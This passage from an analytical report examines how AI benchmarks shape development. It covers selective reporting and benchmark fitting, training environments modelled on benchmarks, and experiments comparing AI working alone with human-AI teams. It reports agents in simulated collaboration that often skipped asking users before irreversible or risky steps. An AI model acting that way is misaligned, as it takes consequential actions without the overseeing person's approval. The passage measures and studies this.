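The larger figure may be too high. As a check, two people labelled 28 of the items. With the automation instructions, they put 21% and 15% of the weight on the unwanted activities, while Claude put 34% there for the same items. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.2 also changed the ranking of items considerably, with rank correlations of 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation. The categories are also very broad. A multiple-choice question about a correlation counts as analysing data, but a worker who wants to keep AI out of their data analysis means something much larger.

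The cost audit bears more directly on what developers do. For half the items, the cheapest way to improve the score was supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), at a median cost of about $8,500. For 14% of items, it was more pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, at a median of $250,000. If every item counts equally, a developer has good reason to go after the cheap points first. Haupt and colleagues calculated these costs for a model with four billion parameters and estimated noise from an even smaller one, both several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models.

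None of the items measures how much a person is helped, so the audit can't provide a spillover value for the model. Haupt and colleagues also don't calculate a final set of best weights. The audit is most useful for showing how a designer with better data could choose weights openly.

### Selective reporting and gaming

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, provides good evidence that developers will make some effort to get a good score. Anyone can send it a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated an undisclosed policy that let companies test private versions of a model and withdraw results. Some companies tested many versions before a release and published only the best, according to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

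A company can move up a benchmark ranking without building anything different, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. If it tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed voters proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave the makers of proprietary models more data on what voters like. The researchers concluded that models were becoming fitted to the Arena rather than better in general. Fitting a model to the Arena changes the product, so it is closer to the response that critics of benchmarks describe. But the Arena is an awkward example for critics of solo tests, because its scores come from real people. Those voters judge the AI rather than do a task with it, yet developers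 pursued their approval. Developers would probably also pursue a high rank in a prominent team evaluation, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope, and they might game it in the same ways.

Speech recognition shows more directly when models are fitted to tests. Researchers can play a model a benchmark recording whose official transcript is wrong and see whether it writes the speaker's words or the transcript's. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that many of the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the transcript's wording instead of the speaker's. This tendency often weakened with new speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found at least one sign of such fitting in most of the models it tested. Some models reproduced the expected words where the researchers had masked the audio. The developers may not have intended this, because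 benchmark data can get into training data by accident.

A broader test found much less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 general AI models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they then compared nine for which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with ten for which none had. If developers were gaming the benchmarks they report, their models should look more capable on the first group.

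The study did find a gap, but it was only 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the leading models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result could easily be chance. Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, paid for this test of whether developers game benchmarks and employs two of the study's authors.

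The finding is evidence against widespread gaming of individual tests, though nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule it out. It provides little evidence about whether benchmarks steer development. If a company concentrated on programming because SWE-bench is prominent, its models would probably also improve on programming tests that nobody reports, and Ho and colleagues' comparison would show no gap. The study also could not detect a shift from assistance to solo work, because nearly all the benchmarks in both groups test AI working without people.

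Ho and colleagues found some specialisation. Anthropic's models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The team calls this weak evidence that the companies have different aims. Benchmarks might have caused the difference, but so might the companies' choice of customers.

Gains on familiar tests also may not carry over to a new one. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including one with four billion parameters, beat the company's older and much larger Qwen2.5-72B on many public benchmarks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that none of the original Qwen3 models beat Qwen2.5-72B on a new test of office-style agent work. Alibaba may have built toward the public tests, or the new test may need different skills.

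### Training tasks that resemble benchmarks

Training budgets are better evidence of what developers are trying to build. Much of the training of recent models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. The task and the software around it make up a training environment, such as a copy of a shopping website or a software project with a bug to fix.

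A training environment has nearly the same parts as an agent benchmark: a task, a set of tools and a scoring rule. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. One common type of environment gives the model a software project with failing tests and rewards it for making them pass, as SWE-bench Verified does. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has offered to pay outsiders to build environments based on well-known benchmarks. An employee of one supplier said customers wanted environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

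AI developers spend large sums on training environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, typically for about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Palazzolo reported in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that sells environments, reached a valuation of $750 million.

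Two prominent researchers have said that benchmarks directly influence these choices. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was running another AI company when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He was trying to explain why AI models did so well on tests but had so little economic effect. He said that reinforcement learning forces a company to choose what to train on, and that teams take inspiration from the tests because they want good scores at release. He thought they did this inadvertently.

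Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was blunter a month later in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, writing that teams inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks and that "training on the test set is a new art form". Benchmarks and this type of training both need answers that a computer can check, so developers can base training tasks on almost any benchmark.

Both men know the field well, but neither gave examples from a particular company, and Sutskever presented his account as a possible explanation. Other writers treat the practice as common knowledge without documenting it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), for instance, says people assume developers tailor their training to SWE-bench.

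Some of what Barber and Denain heard is evidence against the idea that developers build toward benchmark scores. An interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a supplier observed that training on mathematics doesn't carry over well to other abilities, which would matter less to a company that cared only about scores. Programming environments were becoming more like a programmer's real working conditions, with project-management software and code editors. Business tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, were a major area of growth. One supplier said that developers focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which suggests that their choices depend both on what customers want and on what can be scored.

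Interviewees also reported growing interest in environments where the AI exchanges several messages with a user, whereas benchmarks typically give it one request. If they are right, developers were starting to train for interaction before most benchmarks rewarded it, which is hard to explain if scores alone decide what companies build. But in most of the interview examples, including the expense reports, an AI does the whole task alone, and interviewees expected more long tasks that an agent carries out from start to finish.

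### Scores that developers publish at release

Release documents show which results a company wants customers to see. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers in mid-2026 evaluated their leading models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, mainly on long agent tasks and on tasks chosen for their economic value. Older question-and-answer tests have become less important. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU scores. A company may leave out a test because every good model now does well on it, because it costs too much to run, or because the result would be unflattering.

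*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares the main results that four developers published for their models. On seven benchmarks of programming and agent work, the developers reported 20 of 28 possible scores. All four included SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and two included GDPval. On seven tests of whether a model can use information from any part of a long document, they reported none of the 28 possible scores in their main results. That ability would help anyone who asks an assistant about a long contract, so usefulness alone doesn't explain which benchmarks developers report.

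Almost all the popular tests on that list score an AI working alone. The closest to an exception is a newer version of tau-bench, which includes a simulated customer and was reported by two of the developers. The comparison doesn't include a team evaluation, so it cannot show that developers passed over an available one. They may report solo scores largely because few other well-known scores exist.

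Developers also use benchmarks internally, and stop when they lose confidence in them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified from its internal evaluations and gave unreliable grading as a reason. A company that wanted only publicity would have less need to run a test internally or worry about its grading. The decision suggests that benchmarks inform OpenAI's technical work, and that the company doesn't accept them uncritically.

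### What a causal test would need

The evidence so far shows that developers choose flattering results, sometimes fit models to particular tests, and buy training tasks that resemble benchmarks. It does not establish what they would have built if the benchmarks had been different. A company whose customers want software that fixes bugs would have a reason to buy the same training tasks even if SWE-bench didn't exist.

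One partial method is to publish some of a benchmark's tasks and keep the rest secret, as *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes. A model that does better on the published tasks than on the secret ones has probably seen the published tasks or their answers. But this comparison detects only familiarity with particular questions, because if a company set out to improve its model at the whole type of task, the model would do equally well on both sets.

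The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated once developers knew what sort of questions to expect. The scores may have converged because developers targeted the tested skills, or because AI was improving at almost everything.

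A convincing experiment would change the benchmarks without changing what customers want. Suppose evaluators wrote 40 sets of tasks, one for each of 40 similar kinds of office work. They would publish 20 randomly chosen sets on a well-publicised leaderboard and keep the other 20 secret. If later AI models improved more at the published kinds of work, the leaderboard would be the likely reason, because the random selection would be unrelated to customers' needs. The evaluators would have to measure progress with new questions so that models could not succeed by remembering old ones.

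To test the claim about replacement, the evaluators would also choose at random whether each leaderboard scored the AI alone or a person working with it. For every kind of work, they would then measure how well the AI did alone and how much it helped people. If the claim is right, AI would improve more at working alone and less at helping people in the kinds of work where the leaderboard scored the AI alone.

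The experiment would be difficult to run. Training for one kind of office work may improve the others, which would make the leaderboard's effect look smaller than it was. There are few leading developers, and they might ignore a leaderboard that their customers had never heard of. Paying people to take part in 40 sets of tasks would also be expensive.

An easier test could be to look back at whether progress in a skill sped up after a benchmark for it appeared, compared with similar skills that had none. But people tend to write benchmarks for skills that are already valuable or about to become possible, so progress might have sped up anyway. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified doesn't help much either, because other tests of programming without human help were ready to take its place.

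*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a before-and-after comparison of this kind to study a related question, whether access to a higher-scoring model makes programmers more productive. No study appears to have used one to examine what developers choose to build, and no experiment appears to have randomised the benchmarks. The closest work is Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks, which is correlational. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes even the simpler question of how much benchmark progress is genuine as unanswered, and calls for a shared "observatory" to track scores over time.

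Developers' records of the training tasks they buy would be more informative than benchmark scores. The records would show what share of the tasks included a user, and whether that share changed after a benchmark such as tau-bench became popular. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that the suppliers of these tasks could reconstruct only part of this information, since they often don't know how developers use the tasks.

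## Does a model that works better alone also help people more?

Benchmarks that test AI models working alone do the least harm if training a model to work alone also makes it a much better assistant. Measuring this spillover requires testing both how well a model works alone and how much it helps someone.

Ideally, researchers would train one model further on solo work and check whether people then did better with it. Instead, they have mostly compared existing models, which differ in size, age and maker as well as in solo skill. A model may also be good at both working alone and helping people simply because its developer trained it for both.

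### A more accurate model can be a worse partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a simple team in which an AI model recommends an answer and gives its confidence, and a person either accepts the answer or ignores it and does the task. The team gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses β points for a mistake. If the person does the task, the team also loses λ points for the effort, and the person gets the answer right with probability a.

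If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns p − (1 − p)β points on average. Doing the task earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. The person should therefore accept the answer when p is at least a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose the person is always right (a = 1), a mistake subtracts one point (β = 1), and doing the task subtracts half a point (λ = 0.5). The person should then accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. Without AI, the person earns half a point per case, or 50 points in 100 cases.

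Suppose two models report their confidence accurately. Model A is certain and right in 40 of 100 cases, and 70% confident in the other 60. Model B is certain and right in 60 cases, but can only guess in the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when working alone | 82 | 80 |
| Points when working alone | 64 | 60 |
| Cases in which the person accepts the answer | 40 | 60 |
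| Points for the person and model together | 70 | 80 |

Model A would score higher on a solo benchmark, but the person does better with Model B. Most of Model A's advantage comes from cases where it is right 70% of the time, which is not reliable enough for the person to skip the work. Model B saves the person effort in 20 more cases than Model A does.

Bansal and colleagues also trained simple prediction models, either for accuracy or for the team's expected payoff. On an artificial dataset that they built to show the effect, training for the team cut one model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, which covered credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, training for the team usually raised the expected payoff, which they calculated from the models' confidence. But it lowered the payoff from the actual decisions in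 every comparison.

The work proves that the most accurate model doesn't always make the best team. It doesn't show that this happens often, and it represents the person with a formula that always treats the model's confidence as correct and makes the best choice. The effect also shrinks as models improve. If a model were 99% likely to be right in every case, the person in the example should accept all its answers, and the most accurate model would make the best team.

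### Tests in which AI plays the partner

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare solo work with teamwork using recent models. None of them includes a real person as the partner.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on seven realistic work tasks. In automation mode, the model produced the finished work. In augmentation mode, it wrote guidance for a weaker AI model, which then did the work. A panel of AI judges compared the results in pairs, with their sources hidden, using a separate marking guide for each task. The team repeated the procedure ten times.

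Models' rankings when working alone correlated only modestly with their rankings when guiding a weaker model. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no guidance. Only one assistant's guidance improved the weaker model's average results across all tasks.

These results suggest a small spillover, but the worker and the judges were all AI models. A weak model may follow bad advice that a person would ignore, or fail to use good advice that a person would understand. People also know things about their jobs that an assistant doesn't. The modest correlation is stronger evidence than the change of winner, because small differences can decide which of several good models comes first. Rankings don't show how much better one model's help was than another's.

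*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run programs and change files through a computer's command line. It tested 11 models on 101 tasks, running each model in each of three agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In solo mode, the agent received full instructions at the start. In collaborative mode, the AI model GLM-5.3 played a user who followed a script, revealing the requirements gradually, changing some of them and occasionally making a risky request.

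Automatic checks scored the finished work in both modes. In collaborative mode, another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, also graded the agent's conduct, such as whether it asked before doing something irreversible. The table shows four of the models running in Codex.

| Model | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with the simulated user | Conduct score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4% | 62.4% | 43.1 |
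| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.5% | 49.5% | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.5% | 55.5% | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 45.5% | 61.2% | 57.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12 points higher than Claude Opus 5 when each worked alone, but 6 points lower when each worked with the simulated user. A buyer choosing by the solo score would have picked the weaker model for this kind of collaboration.

Such reversals were not typical. Across all 33 combinations, the published scores show a correlation of about 0.8 between completing tasks alone and completing them with the simulated user, but only about 0.4 between solo success and conduct. Solo success therefore seems to predict whether an agent will finish the work with a user much better than it predicts how well the agent will deal with that user. Even when agents completed a task with the user, they failed at least one check of their conduct 91% of the time.

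The scoring may explain part of the weaker correlation. An agent gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles at least 75% of those situations perfectly, so a small change in behaviour can change the score a lot. Conduct scores also depend on the agent program. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5 in Claude Code but only 14.6 in Terminus-2, a research program. Liu and colleagues multiply task success by conduct to get a joint score, so their best result, 37.6%, sounds worse than it is. The agent that earned it completed 62.4% of the tasks.

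The simulated user gives instructions and answers questions but does none of the work. RealCLI can therefore show whether an agent copes with a user, but not whether a person would achieve more with the agent than without it.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) took more care to separate teamwork from solo skill in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They tested 18 models on the 240 tasks in their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. Each model tried every task alone with all the facts, then worked in a small team. Only the tasks it solved alone counted toward its teamwork score. One teammate followed a fixed script and caused a problem, such as by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The others were smaller AI models, each given some of the facts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with extra reasoning, scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100.

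In one task, the model places orders for a university purchasing team. A supplier announces that its prices will rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an £18,640 order due to be placed that day. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders, although it could do the whole task when working alone.

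Wu and colleagues conclude that general capability doesn't guarantee good teamwork, but their data also show that it helps a great deal. Across 17 of the models, teamwork scores had a 0.92 correlation with a public index of general capability, so capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in those scores. Because models lost no points for tasks they couldn't solve alone, this is better evidence of a large benefit to teamwork than a simple comparison of solo and team scores would be.

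However, the 17 models range from fairly weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The pattern disappears among the six most capable models. The three from Anthropic rank above the three from Google and OpenAI on capability but below them as teammates, so the companies' training choices may explain the difference. A company choosing among the leading models would learn little about their teamwork from the capability index.

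Stronger models also did worse at handling conflict, one of the eight areas of teamwork. The leading models always found the best way to split resources when they worked alone, but reached it only 14% of the time with a teammate who made threats and appealed to guilt. The team lost little, because the deals the models accepted were worth 95% of the best possible on average.

### What happens when people get a stronger model

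Experiments with real people are rarer and mostly use older models. For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab had 243 programmers work with one of seven models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat. The models in the study's first version included GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Code Llama, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024).

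Programmers generally got more done with models that scored higher on coding benchmarks, but a large difference in scores did not mean an equally large difference in productivity. The programmers' preferences among models did not correlate with how well they performed. Rankings based on people's votes, such as Chatbot Arena, may therefore not show which model helps people most.

The economist Ali Merali has run two larger experiments on how much difference a stronger model makes. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with no AI. For each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

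A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, recruited mostly through an online research platform. Merali randomly gave each of them one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a business report and analysing the results of a marketing test. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

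Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Each year of model progress also cut the time for a task by about 8%. The saving was about 11% a year for analysis and writing, and about 5% for tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, though the 5% could have been due to chance. Participants had only a text chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful today's agents would be for those tasks.

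Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to larger training runs and the rest to better methods. That split is uncertain because the estimated effect of larger training runs alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). The overall effect of newer models is better established (p ≈ 0.04).

Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and the same kind of graders marked the quality of their answers. A tenfold increase in compute raised the models' grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether their model was weak or strong.

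People therefore improved on the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but did considerably worse with the best models than those models did alone. Many participants could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. The experiment was not designed to find out why they did worse, but Merali suggests that people can improve only on work that is slightly better than their own, and bring much better work down toward their own level. Alternatively, many participants may have used the model for only part of the task. On average, participants rated their use of it at 3.6 out of 5.

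Merali may also have missed a trend in quality. There were only around 40 people in each group, with one group for each of the 13 models and one without AI, so a few unusual averages could hide a moderate improvement. The translators' grades, by contrast, rose with better models. The results may differ because a professional can check a translation more easily than a consulting report, or because the older models in the translation experiment produced work too poor for people to make worse.

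*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants had to identify the cause of a problem and write a response. An AI assistant made both more and less educated participants quicker and more likely to find the cause, and it nearly closed the gap between the two groups on that part of the task. But the experiment compared an assistant with no assistant, so it cannot show whether a model that works better alone would have helped more. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review of many experiments, is more relevant to that question. It found that AI improved people's results by a wide margin when it was better than they were at the task, but not when it was worse.

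### How large the spillover is

When models get better at working alone, they also appear to help people more in most kinds of work, but much of the improvement doesn't carry over. The best evidence comes from programming, translation and short analytical tasks, where people with stronger models worked faster or got more done. The evidence is weakest for the quality of analytical work. In Merali's second experiment, grades for the models' own work rose with compute, but grades for work people did with the models' help did not. This suggests that stronger models did little or nothing for the quality of people's work, although people still saved time.

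The evidence on longer work with agents comes only from simulated users. It suggests that an agent that completes more tasks alone will usually complete more with a user too. The agent's behaviour toward the user improves less reliably, which matters most when a person has to authorise risky steps or keep track of changing requirements.

These studies suggest that solo scores exaggerate how much more useful a new model will be to the people who work with it. None of them shows that training for solo work has made models less helpful overall, as in the harshest hypothetical case in the previous section. Developers might have made faster progress on assistance by training for it directly, but these comparisons can't show how much faster.

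If a model's gains when working alone only partly carry over to the people using it, that gap may itself encourage replacement. If a model's report earns a 6 and a report by a consultant using the same model earns a 4.3, a client who cares only about the grade has a reason to leave the consultant out, even if nobody publishes a leaderboard.

### What a decisive study would look like

In a decisive study, a developer would further train two copies of the same model, one on solo tasks and the other on working with people, using the same amount of computing for each. Researchers would then randomly assign professionals to the original model, either new version, or no AI. They would also have each version do the same tasks alone.

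The spillover would be the rise in people's results with the solo-trained version, divided by the rise in that version's own results. Comparing the solo-trained version with the one trained with people would show how much help the developer had given up by concentrating on solo work. Because all the versions would share an origin, differences between companies could not explain the results.

The study would need to be large. In Merali's second experiment, grades had a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. If solo training raised the model's own grade by half a point, a spillover of 0.5 would raise the assisted grade by a quarter of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need roughly 800 independent pieces of graded work for each version of the model. They could use fewer if each person worked with several versions in a random order.

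The choice of tasks also matters. Luo and colleagues designed programming tasks to need both a person and an AI, and the AI alone scored close to zero on them, which leaves too little variation to measure gains in solo skill. Tasks that models already do perfectly leave no room for improvement. The best tasks would come from several occupations and be ones the original model completes about half the time, with graders recording both quality and time.

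The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests three ways to test models with people: controlled online studies, comparisons in people's normal work, and competitions between human-AI teams. Online studies are easier to control, but participants have little time to learn what a model is good at. A workplace trial could last for months, long enough for people to learn when to trust the model. Competitions would suit this study only if the organisers assigned the models at random. Only developers can make the different versions, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

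## How to measure whether a person and an AI do better together

A person can do better work with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. Uplift and synergy measure these two things separately. If P is the person's score alone, A is the AI's score alone and T is the team's score, then:

- uplift = T − P
- synergy = T − max(P, A), where max(P, A) is the higher of the two solo scores

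Suppose the person scores 70 alone, the AI 80 alone and the team 76. The uplift is 76 − 70 = 6, and the synergy is 76 − 80 = −4. The AI's vendor can truthfully advertise that people score six points higher with its product, even though the AI scores four points higher without them. A customer needs all three scores to check both differences.

Synergy was positive in one experiment from earlier sections and negative in another. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, programmers working alone did far better than Copilot alone, so uplift and synergy were both about 12 percentage points. In Merali's second experiment, the uplift on analysis and writing was about 0.8 points out of 7, but the best models did so much better alone that synergy with them was below −1.7 points.

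Some studies call uplift "augmentation". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human augmentation", which is easy to confuse with augmentation in the economists' sense. If a person scores 70 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the two score 76 together, the trial counts as a success by their definition, although an employer who saw all three scores might decide to automate the task. They recommend measuring uplift when a person has to do the work for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Synergy is the more useful measure when an employer is free to hand the whole task to the AI.

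### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. Each paper had to report an original experiment, include enough statistics to calculate an effect size, and measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

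To compare experiments with different scoring scales, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples. If the scores in the example above had a standard deviation of 10 points, the uplift would be about 0.6 and the synergy about −0.4.

The real averages had the same signs, with an uplift of 0.64 and a synergy of −0.23. So AI usually helped people, but the teams usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Synergy averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. There were only 34 effect sizes for creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

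It mattered even more who was better alone. When the person was better, synergy averaged +0.46. When the AI was better, it averaged −0.54, although the teams still beat the person alone by 0.74. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, including two on which the AI was 73% accurate:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
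| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird result, but they did not test it. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If a person follows a better adviser only some of the time, their combined score will tend to fall between the person's score alone and the AI's.

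The averages leave out some of the best reasons to pair a person with an AI. The review excludes tasks that neither could do alone, and many of the experiments it covers measured only accuracy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that most of the experiments also lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Synergy was higher in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

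Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. In it, AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
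| Average uplift (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Average synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Experiments that tested the AI alone | 106 of 106 | 54 of 451 |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the second is a real replication. It doesn't show that teamwork has got worse, because the synergy estimates have overlapping confidence intervals and the tasks differ. Removing outlying experiments changes the newer figure to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and call for larger independent checks. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's.

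The last row of the table may matter most to someone reading a new study. Almost nine in ten of the recent experiments never tested the AI alone, so they can show that AI helped people, but not whether people working with the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself.

### Why a team can do worse than its AI

A model by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, helps to explain negative synergy. A person hears the AI's advice and then decides. Let c be the chance that someone who would have been wrong accepts right advice, and w the chance that someone who would have been right accepts wrong advice. With P and A as the chances that the person and the AI are right alone, the team's chance of being right is:

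T = P + A(1 − P)c − (1 − A)Pw

The second term is what the person gains from right advice, and the third is what they lose to wrong advice. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Under that assumption, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time would produce these results in 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
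| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The AI can correct the person in 24 cases and mislead them in 14. If the person accepts the right advice in 12 of the 24 and the wrong advice in 6 of the 14, the team scores 70 + 12 − 6 = 76, as in the opening example. If the person instead accepts the right advice in 18 cases and the wrong advice in 4, the team scores 84, and the synergy rises from −4 to +4 with the same AI.

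To beat the AI, the person has to accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If c and w are equal, the formula reduces to T = P + (A − P)c, so the team's score stays between 70 and 80 however much the person trusts the AI.

**Accepting wrong advice.** Fügener and colleagues used data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. One group of 146 people worked alone. Another 160 saw recommendations from an image classifier that was right on 77 of the 100 images. The researchers fitted lines to estimate how people's accuracy varied with the AI's certainty. When the AI was 90% certain, estimated accuracy was 72% without advice and 91% with it. When the AI was 30% certain, advice lowered estimated accuracy from 53% to 46%. At about 47% certainty, estimated accuracy was the same with or without advice.

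Showing a third group of 152 people how certain the AI was hardly changed their overall accuracy. They gave less weight to wrong advice, but also slightly less to right advice.

**Rejecting correct advice.** In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but did not see the histories. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

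The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Since average uplift was about zero and the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, synergy must have been negative for many of them.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. First, the radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but not far enough. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same error in a separate experiment. By itself, this error would make the AI less helpful but not harmful.

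The second error can make the AI's advice harmful. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the X-ray has a shadow that is three times as common in sick patients. The radiologist should put the chance of illness at 75%. If the AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, the flag adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 75%. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength will raise it to 90%.

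Radiologists may learn to use such advice, or at least to accept it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%, though some still rejected half. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patients' death rate. The falling rejection rate could mean better judgment or more deference, because agreement with the AI doesn't show whether it was right.

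Even someone who accepts all of an AI's right advice and rejects all of its wrong advice has to spend time telling them apart. Accuracy scores leave this time out. The clearest evidence about it comes from METR's trials with programmers, which measured time.

### METR's trials with programmers

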